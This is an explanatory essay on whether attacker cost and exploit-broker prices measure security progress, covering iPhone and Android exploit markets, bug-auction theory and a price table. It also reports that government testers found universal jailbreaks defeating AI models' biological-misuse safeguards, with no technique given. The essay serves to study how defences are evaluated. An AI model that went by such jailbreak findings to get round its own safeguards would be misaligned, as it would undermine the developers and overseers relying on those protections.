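# Attacker cost and exploit prices as measures of security progress

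## What a measure of attacker cost should capture

Attacker cost is the money, time and skill that someone must spend to break into a computer system or to get an AI model to do what its developer has forbidden. Security engineers are interested in it because they cannot measure security directly. A secure system prevents every unauthorised use, and Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that this is hard to prove, because the designer would have to show that he had foreseen every possible threat. But people can observe how long attackers work and what they charge, and defenders now cite such figures as evidence that their products are getting safer.

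In January 2019 Zerodium, a company that buys ways of breaking into phones and computers and supplies them mainly to governments, raised its top offer for taking over an iPhone without any action by the owner from $1.5 million to $2 million. Ars Technica read the rise as a sign both of growing demand and that "reliably compromising these targets is becoming increasingly hard". Schneier (2019), in *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, reprinted the passage on his security blog. It is easy to go from this reading to the popular claim that iPhones are safer because a way into one now sells for millions.

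The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 provides the AI counterpart. Specialists at the Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's protections against requests for help with biological misuse. They needed more than 7 hours to defeat those of another system released six months later. The UK government called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

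Both arguments use an attacker's effort or reward as evidence of how strong a defence is. Whether that inference holds depends on what the number measures and what else could have changed it.

### The terms, through one attack

Suppose a government agency wants to read the messages on one particular iPhone, and the part of the Safari browser that draws web pages has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain something, in this case the ability to run the agency's own instructions inside the browser.

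That does not yet give the agency access to the messages. Apple confines the page-drawing part of Safari to a sandbox, a process with very little access to the rest of the phone, so the agency needs another exploit to escape the sandbox and probably a third to get past the protections around the core of the operating system. The whole sequence, from first contact with the device to control of it, is called a full chain. The sandbox is a mitigation, meaning it makes bugs harder to exploit without removing them. A chain is one-click if the owner must open a link for the attack to work, and zero-click if it needs no action from the owner, as when the attack runs on the arrival of a message.

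Until Apple releases a fix, the browser flaw is a zero-day. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, the name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the problem. Once Apple has fixed it, the flaw becomes an n-day, which attackers can still use against phones whose owners have not installed the update. If the agency has no staff who can find such flaws, it can go to an exploit broker, a company like Zerodium that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments.

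Suppose the researcher writing the sandbox escape asks an AI model for help, and the model refuses. Its developer has trained it to refuse such requests and may also run a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks harmful answers. Both are safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets the model to answer anyway, and a universal jailbreak is one method that works on most requests in a forbidden category. (Brokers also use "jailbreak" for the takeover of an iPhone.) The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so it reports how long the search took, not just whether it succeeded.

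### Cost, price, time and value

What an attack costs to make, what it sells for, how long it takes, and what it is worth to its user are four different quantities, but people who argue about exploit markets tend to treat them as one. Mark Dowd, who founded the exploit company Azimuth Security and sold to intelligence agencies, explains well how they differ in *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

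Most of the cost, on his account, comes after the discovery. Public researchers often release exploits that work on the two phones on their desk. Taking an exploit from working perhaps 70% of the time to more than 95%, on a wide range of devices, is often most of the work. The seller must then keep it working. A new software release may require no change, or it may force the seller to rewrite the crucial parts, and a chain of five exploits needs more of this upkeep than a chain of three. Dowd said this upkeep is why agencies do not hoard dozens of browser exploits, as outsiders often imagine they do.

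An exploit's price depends on more than the cost of building it. Zerodium offered "up to" $2.5 million for a full chain on Android, but Dowd thought almost nothing a researcher brings in would match the ideal case that figure describes. Sellers can also sell the same exploit several times, sometimes to different agencies of one country. Suppose a chain costs $1 million to build and three agencies each buy a copy for $600,000. If a new mitigation doubles the cost to $2 million, the seller can keep the price at $600,000 and still profit by finding a fourth buyer. In this hypothetical case, the defence has improved a great deal but the price has not changed. The price can also collapse while the cost stays the same. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that a zero-day on criminal forums typically sold for over $5,000 and lost most of that price once the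 vendor had patched the flaw. How far we can infer cost from price is a question for economic theory.

Time seems the easiest of the four to measure, but its cost depends on who does the work. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the 7 hours in the AI Security Institute's test come to $1,400, which a serious criminal could easily afford. However, that figure is for specialists who break AI models for a living, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Converting hours into cost requires knowing how many people have the skill and whether the attacker can hire one of them.

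Exploit buyers want an effect, in Dowd's phrase, and care little about the product that delivers it. He compared two ways into a phone. An attack on the baseband, the chip that connects to the mobile network, earns a researcher more admiration, but the buyer may need a fake base station near the target or a carrier's help. An attack through iMessage may need only the target's Apple ID, and buyers value it far more. Dowd also cites Stagefright, a group of flaws made public in 2015 that affected the great majority of Android phones, as a case where commentators overestimated the value. Leading public researchers worked on it for a long time without producing a stealthy, reliable attack by text message, so at that time it was worth much less than the headlines implied.

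### Why attackers stop

A high cost protects a system only if it changes what attackers do. The usual reasoning is that if an attack costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *G*, it is worthwhile only when *pG* is greater than *C*. A defender can therefore deter an attack by raising *C* or lowering *p* until *pG* no longer exceeds *C*, even if a break-in is still possible. Formal models of security commonly assume that attackers weigh cost against gain in this way. For instance, *Security Attacks on Smart Grid Scheduling and Their Defences* (2018) includes this among the basic assumptions of its game between an electricity company and an attacker.

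*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker for whom each unit of effort costs *c* and has a chance *s* of breaching the system. A gain of *G* justifies at most *G/c* units of effort. If *s* is so small that *G/c* units would produce less than one expected breach, a rational, risk-neutral attacker never starts. Above that threshold he attacks, but under the model's assumptions about how effort turns into success, he never uses more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the effort the gain would justify. With a gain of 10 and a unit cost of 1, his effort peaks at about 3.7 units, against a system that one unit breaches about 24% of the time. He spends less on weaker systems because he needs less effort, and less on stronger ones because further effort is no longer worth its cost. As a system hardens, attackers' spending therefore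 rises at first, then falls, eventually to zero. Anyone who measures progress by attackers' budgets needs to know which side of the peak the system is on.

The idea of measuring attacker cost is older than the models. Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed it from the designers of locks and safes under the name "work factor", which compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. This comparison shows whether he can afford the attack, but not whether the gain would make him want to. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who has to type each one at a terminal, at five seconds a try, would need about 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all, so the password might be adequate. An attacker with a computer that tests a million a second would need less than half a second.

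Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that many computer protections do not allow such a calculation. A mechanism may not be vulnerable to systematic attack, so that an attacker can get through only by waiting for a hardware fault or "searching for an error in implementation", and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. This warning applies to the numbers that defenders now quote, because finding a flaw in Safari is a search for an error in implementation, and so, roughly, is finding a universal jailbreak. No one can count the combinations in advance. All the evidence on attacker cost consists of outside estimates of how long such a search takes, which Saltzer and Schroeder considered very hard to estimate.

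The stopping rule also implies that a cost high enough to deter every criminal may not deter a buyer like the agency in the iPhone example. According to Apple (2025), the only system-level attacks on iPhones that it sees in the wild come from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop and whose users, historically linked to states, aim it at very few people. For such a buyer, *G* can be enormous. One of the hosts who interviewed Dowd remarked that even $10 million for a full chain would be very little compared with the cost of sending people out in trucks to gather the same information.

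### Five questions for any such number

The most basic requirement is sensitivity, meaning that the measure changes when the defence does. The cleanest test would switch one defence on and off and hold everything else fixed. The AI Security Institute's comparison is weaker because it sets one company's system beside another leading system of a later date. The Institute links the progress in biological misuse to layers of protection that several companies had added, which is plausible, but the two systems will have differed in other ways too.

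A measure of attacker cost should not change when only demand or the attackers change. Exploit prices have trouble meeting this requirement. Governments that keep running into locked phones will pay more to open them, as Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* suggested, whether or not the phones have become harder to open. Supply also affects prices. In September 2019, eight months after the price rise, 9to5Mac (2019) reported that Zerodium had cut its offer for a one-click iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said the market was "flooded" because many researchers had turned to iPhones full time. More skilful attackers are bad for iPhone owners, but hardening means that a *given* attacker has to work harder, and a change in the attackers is not evidence of whether that has happened.

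Calculated costs have the same weakness. *Security Without Detection* (2025) analyses a scheme that protects small connected devices by raising the attacker's costs. With the same defence, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 62,400 to 1 for an attacker with expensive computing whose time is worth $50 an hour, and 640 to 1 for one whose time is worth $1 an hour. Even the 10 minutes in the Institute's test partly reflect what was publicly known, because the testers used an already published weakness but had to invent a new method for the later system.

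A measure of attacker cost should be comparable across targets and years. Dowd said that exploits, unlike burgers, are not all the same. A price for "Android" doesn't specify which phones the exploit works on or what happens when it fails. Jailbreak times also vary by target. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute said that his team took about 30 minutes to break the latest models from some companies and about five hours for others. The government's announcement described its 40-fold gain as a change "between model generations", which implies that models in general got better, while the Institute's own caption refers only to two leading systems released six months apart.

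A measure should also be hard to game by people who gain from the figure they produce. A broker who advertises "up to" $2 million gets the publicity at once and may never pay the sum. Bekrar had a buyer's interest in the market when he called it flooded. An AI company can concentrate its effort on the category of requests that testers examine most closely. This need not involve bad faith, since biological misuse is a sensible thing to defend first. Davies described the result, in which a model looks very robust in its developer's published safety documentation, but people on Twitter are soon posting toxic output from it.

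*Does the number track harm?* This is the hardest of the five questions to answer, and the one that matters most to the public. The AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the measurement does not capture whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. For phones, the uncertainty is about what attackers do when a full chain becomes too expensive. Dowd expected smaller agencies that can no longer afford the best tools to fall back on n-days and second-rate tools. He also expected people across the trade to ask whether they need to compromise the whole device, when less access might yield the data they want. The price of a full chain could then rise for years while the agency in the example keeps reading the messages it wants.

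## What economic theory says a price reveals

In a competitive market, goods sell over time for about what they cost to make, because high prices attract new producers and low prices drive some out. If exploits followed this rule, anyone could judge how secure a product is from the price of an exploit for it. In *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist then at Harvard, used this idea to propose a market in which a software company pays outside testers for reports of defects. Testers would compete, and the market price for finding, demonstrating and reporting a defect would measure the product's quality.

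### A floor and a ceiling

In a companion paper, *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Schechter defined the "cost to break" a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor, except that Schechter thought a market could supply the estimate they considered hard to make. He wanted companies to be able to compete on security. Customers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so companies earned nothing by investing in security. Some advertised security features, but competitors quickly copied them, whereas a cost to break stated in dollars would be harder to copy.

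A company could set a lower bound on the cost to break its own product by offering a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairing each one until the reports stopped. Anyone able to find a flaw for less than the reward would already have reported it, so the remaining flaws must cost at least that much to find. The company could set an upper bound on the cost to break a competitor's product by offering to buy one working exploit for it. If a tester sells the exploit for $100, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $100. A company with a lower bound of $250 could then claim that its product is more secure than a competitor's with an upper bound of $100.

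The claim no longer holds once the competitor fixes the flaw. Schechter therefore wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase without giving the competitor the details. Withholding them would also leave the competitor's customers exposed.

His later work was more cautious about what such a figure covers. He tried to model attacks on networks as economists model burglary, but found that many of the variables were hard to pin down and changed quickly. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2007), a project summary he wrote with Harvard colleagues, separates security strength from security risk. Strength, the only one of the two that corresponds to hardening, is the expected cost of finding a vulnerability. Risk also depends on how many potential attackers there are, what they stand to gain and what danger they face.

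### Ozment's auction and Böhme's derivatives

Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, argued in *Bug Auctions* (2004) that Schechter had designed an auction with a single buyer. Only the maker of a product can fix it, and if the maker pays anonymous reporters, anyone who trades a flaw on the black market will be tempted to sell it to the maker as well. In this auction, the reward starts low, rises until someone claims it, and then drops back to its starting value. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a larger reward, but another tester may report it first, and that risk keeps the reward close to the cost of finding the flaw.

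In Ozment's example, a company sets a minimum reward of $250, which grows by a dollar an hour according to his arithmetic. Testers report four flaws soon after release and then nothing for 32 days. The reward reaches $1,018, and the company tells the trade press that nobody has claimed it.

That figure is informative only if people were looking for flaws. If nobody searched during the 32 days, the $1,018 reflects only how much time passed. Testers must spend resources on learning the product and on searches that find nothing, whether or not they ever earn a reward. Ozment therefore stressed attracting them with a generous opening reward and a promise to keep the auction running for a minimum time or until it has paid out a minimum sum. The testers must also not agree to hold back reports while the reward climbs, which is why Ozment would keep their number secret. And the company must not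 reset an embarrassing reward by having an accomplice report a flaw that the company planted.

Standard auction theory also assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and draw their valuations from the same distribution. Ozment accepted the first assumption but not the second, because testers in different countries will value the same reward very differently. In this kind of auction, the first tester to claim the reward may therefore not be the one with the lowest costs. He conceded that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also includes transaction costs and risk.

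Rainer Böhme, a German researcher, looked for an indicator that did not depend on anyone handing over a flaw. In the abstract of a 2005 talk, *Vulnerability markets*, he called the existing market "neither structured nor liquid". He compared public challenges to break a product, auctions, brokers, insurance and what he called exploit derivatives. An exploit derivative is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a particular security event happens. If a contract that pays $100 when someone publicly breaks a certain web server this year trades at $30, traders put the chance at roughly 30%, and the price can move every day without anyone revealing how the break would work. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) quotes his conclusion that both derivatives and insurance are acceptable, but derivatives have the advantage of being a timely indicator, while insurance loses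 efficiency through high transaction costs.

So for Böhme a useful price has to be current, have low trading costs and be backed by enough trading. Derivatives would have trouble attracting enough trading. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had tried to sell exploits himself, wrote in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007) that the biggest problem would be finding enough participants. He also pointed out that if a well-known Oracle expert started buying contracts on a flaw in Oracle, everyone else would buy them too. Even with heavy trading, the price would reflect the chance of a break within a period. That chance rises when more people search, so the price would not directly measure the cost to break.

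### When price tracks cost

For the trade in exploits themselves, a simple model gives the conditions under which price and cost agree. Suppose a team spends *a* on one attempt to build a full chain, and the attempt succeeds with probability *q*. On average the team needs 1/*q* attempts per success, so each working chain costs *a*/*q*. If the price is higher than that, teams make money on average and more of them enter the business. The extra chains push the price down. If the price is lower, teams lose money and some leave, and the price recovers. With free entry, the long-run price *P* therefore settles at about

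*P* = *a*/*q*

If an attempt costs $400,000 and succeeds one time in four, the break-even price is $400,000 divided by 1/4, or $1.6 million. The team that makes the sale may have spent only $400,000 on the attempt that worked, but the price also has to cover an average of three failed attempts for each success.

The phone maker then introduces a mitigation that halves the success rate to one in eight. Eight attempts cost $3.2 million and produce, on average, one chain, worth $1.6 million at the old price. Teams leave until the price reaches $3.2 million. Here the price has doubled because the cost of a chain has doubled, which is what people assume when they cite exploit prices as evidence of hardening.

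The price depends on *a* as well as *q*, however. If other employers start offering exploit developers twice the salary, raising the cost of an attempt to $800,000, the price also rises to $3.2 million, even though the phone has not changed.

Teams also differ in how often they succeed. Suppose the best team succeeds half the time, so that its chains cost $800,000, but it cannot build enough for every buyer. The price must then be high enough to keep a team with a one-in-four chance of success in business, so it stays at $1.6 million. Schechter defined the cost to break as the *lowest* expected cost, which here is $800,000, but the market price reflects the cost of the least efficient team that buyers still need.

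### The same rise with no change in the phone

Free entry is a strong assumption, since few people can build these chains and it takes years to train more. Suppose only eight teams each make one attempt a year, with the original one-in-four chance of success. Together they produce two chains a year on average. Three agencies each want one and would pay at most $5 million, $3.2 million and $1.6 million. When they bid against one another, the third agency drops out at $1.6 million and the other two buy at about that price.

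A fourth agency then enters the market, willing to pay up to $4 million. There are still two chains, which now go to the agencies with limits of $5 million and $4 million. The agency with a limit of $3.2 million drops out last, so the price is about $3.2 million. The price has doubled, just as it did after the mitigation, but an attempt still costs $400,000 and succeeds one time in four.

Someone who sees only the two prices cannot tell these cases apart, but someone who also saw the teams' earnings could. After the mitigation, a team earns $3.2 million one time in eight, or $400,000 per attempt on average, which just covers its costs. After the fourth agency arrives, it earns $3.2 million one time in four, or $800,000 per attempt, twice its costs. Such profits should attract new teams, and over several years their chains would bring the price back toward $1.6 million. Bekrar's account of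 a "flooded" iPhone market in 2019 fits this pattern. A price rise caused by hardening would last as long as the hardening did, so a price that has stayed high for ten years is better evidence of hardening than one that rose last January.

### Other things that separate price from cost

With a single serious buyer, the price can fall below cost. Once a team has a working chain, the money it spent on the search is gone, and it will accept $500,000 if the alternative is nothing. A buyer who repeatedly pays less than cost will drive teams out, so the effect is strongest in the short run. Miller said sellers had no central place to find buyers and had to "cold-call" any contact or company that might be interested. According to Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007), he decided after two attempted sales that the business was not worth the trouble. If others drew the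 same conclusion, the remaining teams faced less competition, which would push the price back up over time.

A team that sells an exploit chain exclusively must recover the full $1.6 million from one buyer. If it sells the same chain to three buyers, it breaks even at about $533,000 each. If the market moved from such shared sales to exclusive ones, the typical price would triple without any change in defences. Buyers also cannot be sure that a sale is exclusive, because the seller still knows how the exploit works. Miller quotes Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought vulnerabilities: "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not." Buyers who expect some sellers to break a promise of exclusivity will pay less for it.

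Trend Micro found that an exploit's price collapses after a patch. According to Miller, the price can also collapse when someone else publishes the flaw or when an unrelated patch happens to make the exploit unusable, and sellers usually get no warning. This risk of decay lowers the price of a chain that is already built, because a seller in a hurry has to take a poor offer. Over time, though, it raises the price a team needs to break even. If one chain in five loses its value before the team can sell it, the team must recover its costs from the other four, and the break-even price rises from $1.6 million to $2 million.

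Exploit prices can miss security progress that shortens how long an exploit works after it is sold. Suppose an exploit chain costs $1.6 million and lasts 16 months, so that access costs the buyer $100,000 a month. If the vendor learns to find and fix such flaws in half the time, the chain lasts eight months and access costs $200,000 a month. Each chain still costs the same to build, so its break-even price is unchanged, and some buyers may offer less because it lasts half as long. The price therefore stays level or drops even though the defence has improved greatly.

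Legal risk puts black-market prices above the cost of the work, because criminal sellers need compensation for the chance of prosecution. A seller who thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 million needs another $200,000. In lawful markets, legal risk lowers prices because researchers accept less money for a safe sale. Miller reported that established purchase programmes paid orders of magnitude less than a researcher might get elsewhere, but that many researchers used them because they were quick and relatively safe. Legal worries also stopped people from building markets that could have produced public prices. Around 2003 a researcher named Hoglund reserved zerobay.com for a vulnerability auction site, but The Register (2005) reported that he abandoned it over liability a few days before it was due to open. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (2006) suggested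 that legal threats and uncertainty probably distorted the market enough to make price data hard to extract.

A seller must describe an exploit to get a good price for it, but a description can be enough for the buyer to find the flaw himself. Miller gave the example of WU-FTPD, a file-transfer program. A seller who mentions a reliable flaw of a particular kind that works before login has told the buyer which small part of the code to read. Miller suggested that the seller could prove an exploit works without revealing it by meeting the buyer in person. The buyer would bring the software on disc, and the seller would bring the computer and take it home afterwards. Buyers who cannot check quality in advance have reason to bid cautiously, which pulls prices below cost.

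Secrecy also pushes some prices up and others down, because neither buyers nor sellers know what others have paid. Based on the estimates Miller could collect, a fair price for a flaw in Internet Explorer might have been anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. With a range that wide, a defender could support almost any claimed trend by choosing which two sales to compare.

*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) considers thieves who use one vulnerability against many installations of the same product. More installations make an exploit more valuable without changing what it costs to build. With free entry, this has little effect on the long-run price, but when skilled teams are scarce, the extra value raises the price above cost. Exploit prices for a phone could therefore rise when its market share doubles, even if its security has not improved.

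The number of targets also affects how much protection a given cost provides. Under Schechter's rule of thumb, a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who cannot spread that cost over ten or more thefts. Ozment therefore compared the reward with the total value that the product protects across all customers.

### Whether price is at least an upper bound

A defender of price data can accept all of this and still rely on Schechter's ceiling. If someone bought a working attack for $1.6 million, then an attack was available for $1.6 million, whatever determined the price. This argument is sound, but it depends on several assumptions.

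An exploit's price sets a ceiling on an attacker's cost only if a seller has accepted it, the exploit still works, and the price covers the whole attack. A buyer who pays for a browser exploit but must also buy a sandbox escape has learned the cost of only one part. The seller must also be willing to deal with the attacker in question at the same price. A researcher who sells to his own government for $1.6 million may refuse to sell to a criminal at any price, or may want far more to cover the legal risk, so that sale sets no ceiling on the criminal's cost.

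A sale price is also weaker evidence of what it costs to build an attack than of what it costs to buy one. Ozment observed that any user may find a vulnerability by chance, at no cost. If that user sells it for $100, an attacker could have bought that flaw for $100, but deliberately finding another might cost more. Similarly, a team that has spent millions developing an exploit may sell it cheaply because it needs cash. Repeated sales at a steady price are much better evidence, because sellers who lost money each time would stop. Even then, if sellers sell each exploit several times, the cost of building one could be as high as the total they collect from all its buyers.

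When these conditions hold, a low price is strong evidence of weakness. Financial Cryptography quotes a Kaspersky analyst as saying that in December 2005 two or three rival Russian groups were selling an exploit for an unpatched Windows flaw for $4,000. Until Microsoft issued its fix in early January, that price was an upper limit on the cost of attacking a Windows computer.

A high price is much weaker evidence of strength than a low price is of weakness. If the price of a chain goes from $1.6 million to $3.2 million, the upper bound on its cost has risen, but the true cost may still be $800,000, or a cheaper method may exist that nobody has put up for sale. Anyone who wants to show that a system has become harder to break needs a lower bound on the cost. Schechter's way to find one was to offer a standing reward that people know about, trust and try to win, and that nobody claims. Ozment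 accepted that the reward will not bring in a flaw that is worth more to its finder, or to the black market.

An offer to buy exploits could in principle give an upper or lower bound on the cost of developing one. The offer is an upper bound if sellers accept it, and a lower bound if capable people try to earn it and fail. An outsider has to know which happened to interpret the offer, but the broker advertising it has no obligation to say.

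## Prices that exploit brokers advertise

In September 2015 Zerodium, which Chaouki Bekrar had founded that year, promised $1 million to any team that could take over an iPhone running iOS 9, then the newest version. Unlike a standing price list, this offer had a closing date and a published result. Zerodium (2015) required an attack that began with a web page or a text message, used only zero-days, kept working after a restart, and succeeded on every iPhone from the 5 to the 6s Plus and on several iPads. Sellers had to hand over the source code and exclusive rights, and the company alone decided what qualified. It had set aside $3 million, enough for three winners, and announced one winner when the offer closed after 40 days.

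By Schechter's reasoning, this result puts an upper bound on the price of an attack and weakly suggests a lower one. If Zerodium told the truth, one team accepted $1 million, so a buyer like Zerodium could get an attack for that amount. Nobody claimed the other two prizes, which suggests that few teams could meet the terms in 40 days. But other teams might have succeeded with more time, and a team with a complete exploit chain may have had a better offer from another buyer.

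Zerodium's first standing price list, published later in 2015, offered up to $500,000 for an iPhone exploit. SecurityWeek thought the company was publishing its prices to attract researchers. In August 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that the rival broker Exodus was offering the same amount. Later that year, Zerodium tripled its top offer to $1.5 million. If these prices tracked the iPhone's security, that security would have halved in the autumn of 2015 and tripled a year later.

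According to Apple World Today, Bekrar attributed the 2016 rise to stronger security, saying that prices were "directly linked to the difficulty of making a full chain" and that iOS 10 and Android 7 were much harder to exploit than the versions before them. In 2017, SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $500,000 For Messaging, Email App Exploits* reported that Zerodium had begun offering up to $500,000 for attacks on messaging apps. Bekrar told Wccftech that prices had risen because customers badly wanted these attacks and the apps exposed little code to attack. In January 2019, Zerodium doubled the maximum for WhatsApp and iMessage.

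### The iPhone glut of 2019 and 2020

On 3 September 2019, Zerodium offered more for an Android chain than for an iPhone chain for the first time. It offered up to $2.5 million for a zero-click Android chain with persistence, meaning that it survives a restart, and up to $2 million for the iPhone equivalent. Kovacs, in *Zerodium Offers Up to $2.5 Million for Android Exploits*, also reported that the top offer for a one-click iPhone chain fell from $1.5 million to $1 million, and that the offer for a one-click iMessage attack fell from $1 million to $500,000. Offers for zero-click attacks on iMessage and WhatsApp rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. Security Affairs attributed the WhatsApp increase to growing demand.

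Bekrar attributed these cuts to a flooded market. He told VICE, in *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*, that researchers had "absolutely destroyed" Apple's mitigations and that his company had started refusing some submissions. He said Android was improving with every release, and that he would pay the most for Android exploits until Apple fixed Safari and iMessage.

Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, director of Crowdfense, a competing broker in the United Arab Emirates, agreed that more iPhone chains were for sale but said that not all were "intelligence-grade". Many researchers were chasing top payouts but could not deliver what the buyers needed. If Dowd is right that most of the work lies in making an exploit reliable, brokers can receive many more unfinished chains while the cost of a usable one barely changes.

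Zapparoli Manzoni gave other reasons for Android's high price. Phones run so many versions of Android that a chain for one may fail on another, whereas an iPhone chain will probably work on every iPhone with the same version of iOS. This variety raises an attacker's costs, but it is a side effect of how the Android market works, not a defence Google built. He also said that some "VIPs" were moving to Android, which immediately made a good chain more valuable.

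Outsiders soon treated Zerodium's price list as evidence about security. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the team that protects the EU institutions' computers, suggested that Android's security was possibly improving over that of iOS. It also reported that Zerodium had cut its zero-click iPhone price by $500,000 to $2 million. That price had been $2 million since January, and the cut applied to one-click chains. The $2.5 million Android item had no earlier price for comparison because it was a new entry on the list, as PortSwigger's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* noted.

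As the surplus grew in May 2020, Zerodium said it would stop buying three kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Expects iOS Exploit Prices to Drop as It Announces Surplus*. These were attacks that run code in Safari, sandbox escapes, and privilege escalations, which give an attacker already on the phone more control over it. Together they make up a one-click chain like the one the agency in the earlier example needed. Bekrar said that iOS security was kept from "going to zero" by the difficulty of persistence and by pointer authentication codes, a defence against tampering with the addresses a program keeps in memory. He did not change his prices for zero-click and persistence exploits, which he called "unicorns" in SecurityWeek's *Increased Focus on iOS Hacking Leads to Drop in Exploit Prices* because only a few are available each year.

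He again blamed the number of researchers, and public jailbreaks, which helped them analyze iOS and find bugs faster. Zuk Avraham, who founded the mobile security companies Zimperium and ZecOps, added that high prices had attracted people and that they had more published research to learn from. He also said many were selling their exploits quickly because they expected Apple's next chip to include memory tagging, a mitigation that would make some exploits worth less.

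Public jailbreaks reduce the effort that each attacker needs, which a growing number of researchers does not, so in that respect the phone became easier to attack. None of the buyers, however, pointed to a defence that Apple had removed. Avraham's last point is a problem for using prices to measure security, because if he was right, the *prospect* of a better defence pushed the price down.

Bekrar had an interest in claiming a glut because he buys exploits, and sellers who believe in a glut will accept less. Alfonso de Gregorio of the broker Zeronomicon also reported a surplus of privilege escalation exploits, but he was a buyer too. Google provided better evidence. Days before the September 2019 list, it disclosed five iPhone exploit chains, one of which attackers had used for at least two years.

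### New bidders, and the end of Zerodium's list

The highest public offers have tended to come from newcomers. Zerodium offered $1 million in its first year. Crowdfense, which started in 2017, offered $3 million for an iPhone or Android exploit chain in 2018. It announced the offer in a press release, which VICE's *Startup Offers $3 Million to Anyone Who Can Hack the iPhone* called an unusual move in a secretive industry. Operation Zero, a Russian broker that launched in 2022, raised its top offer for iPhone or Android exploits to $20 million in September 2023, citing high demand (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). In August 2025, Advanced Security Solutions, a company in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $20 million for a way into any phone by text message. The company had started that month, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million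 in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025).

A new buyer has no record of paying the prices it advertises. CPO Magazine thought the simplest explanation for Operation Zero's $20 million offer was that the company did not intend to pay anywhere near that much. 9to5Mac suggested that war and sanctions discourage people from dealing with a Russian company, so it would have to offer more for the same exploit.

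Zerodium did not join this bidding, and its top offer stayed at $2.5 million. ForkLog says its business model had lost its edge by the mid-2020s because rivals such as Crowdfense had more money and because faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the life of exploits, which increased brokers' risk. *Edge Under Siege*, a 2026 report from Trend Micro's enterprise business, TrendAI, surveys public price lists and gives only "last known" prices for Zerodium. The company may still buy exploits privately, so the end of its public list does not prove that it has closed.

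The table lists the top offers in US dollars. A dash means the report named in the last column gives no figure for that category.

| Date | Buyer | iPhone | Android | Chrome | Messaging apps | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2015 | Zerodium, 40-day offer | $1M | – | – | – | Zerodium |
| Late 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | – | – | – | SecurityWeek |
| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5M | $200,000 | – | – | Apple World Today |
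| 2017 | Zerodium | $1.5M zero-click, $1M one-click | – | $150,000 | $500,000 | Wccftech, SecurityWeek |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | $3M | $3M | – | – | VICE |
| Jan 2019 | Zerodium | $2M zero-click, $1.5M one-click | – | – | $1M | Schneier |
| Sept 2019 | Zerodium | $2M zero-click, $1M one-click | $2.5M | – | $1.5M | Kovacs |
| May 2020 | Zerodium | $2M zero-click; some purchases paused | $2.5M | – | – | SecurityWeek |
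| Sept 2023 | Operation Zero | $20M | $20M | – | – | Paganini |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7M | $5M | $3M | $3–5M | 9to5Mac |
| Aug 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20M | $20M | – | – | Red Hot Cyber |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7M | $5M | $2–3M on phones, $1.5M on desktops | – | TrendAI |

### Comparing like with like

Crowdfense's 2019 and 2024 price lists are the best pair for measuring growth because the same buyer published both. The iPhone price rose from $3 million to between $5 million and $7 million, an increase of 67% to 133%. US consumer prices rose by about 23% over those five years, so $3 million in 2019 was worth about $3.7 million in 2024 money, and the increase after inflation was between 35% and 90%. The result also depends on the item chosen. The 2024 list had a top price of $9 million for a zero-click chain delivered by SMS or MMS, according to SecurityWeek's *Company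 Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, and using that price gives a real increase of more than 140%.

The timing of a price rise is no more reliable than its size. SecurityWeek reported that when Operation Zero announced its $20 million offer, its head, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed and had not updated them. He had an obvious interest in making his own offer look normal. But Crowdfense published no new prices between 2019 and 2024, so its jump may combine several years of smaller increases, and an attempt to match it to a particular iPhone release could easily pick the wrong one.

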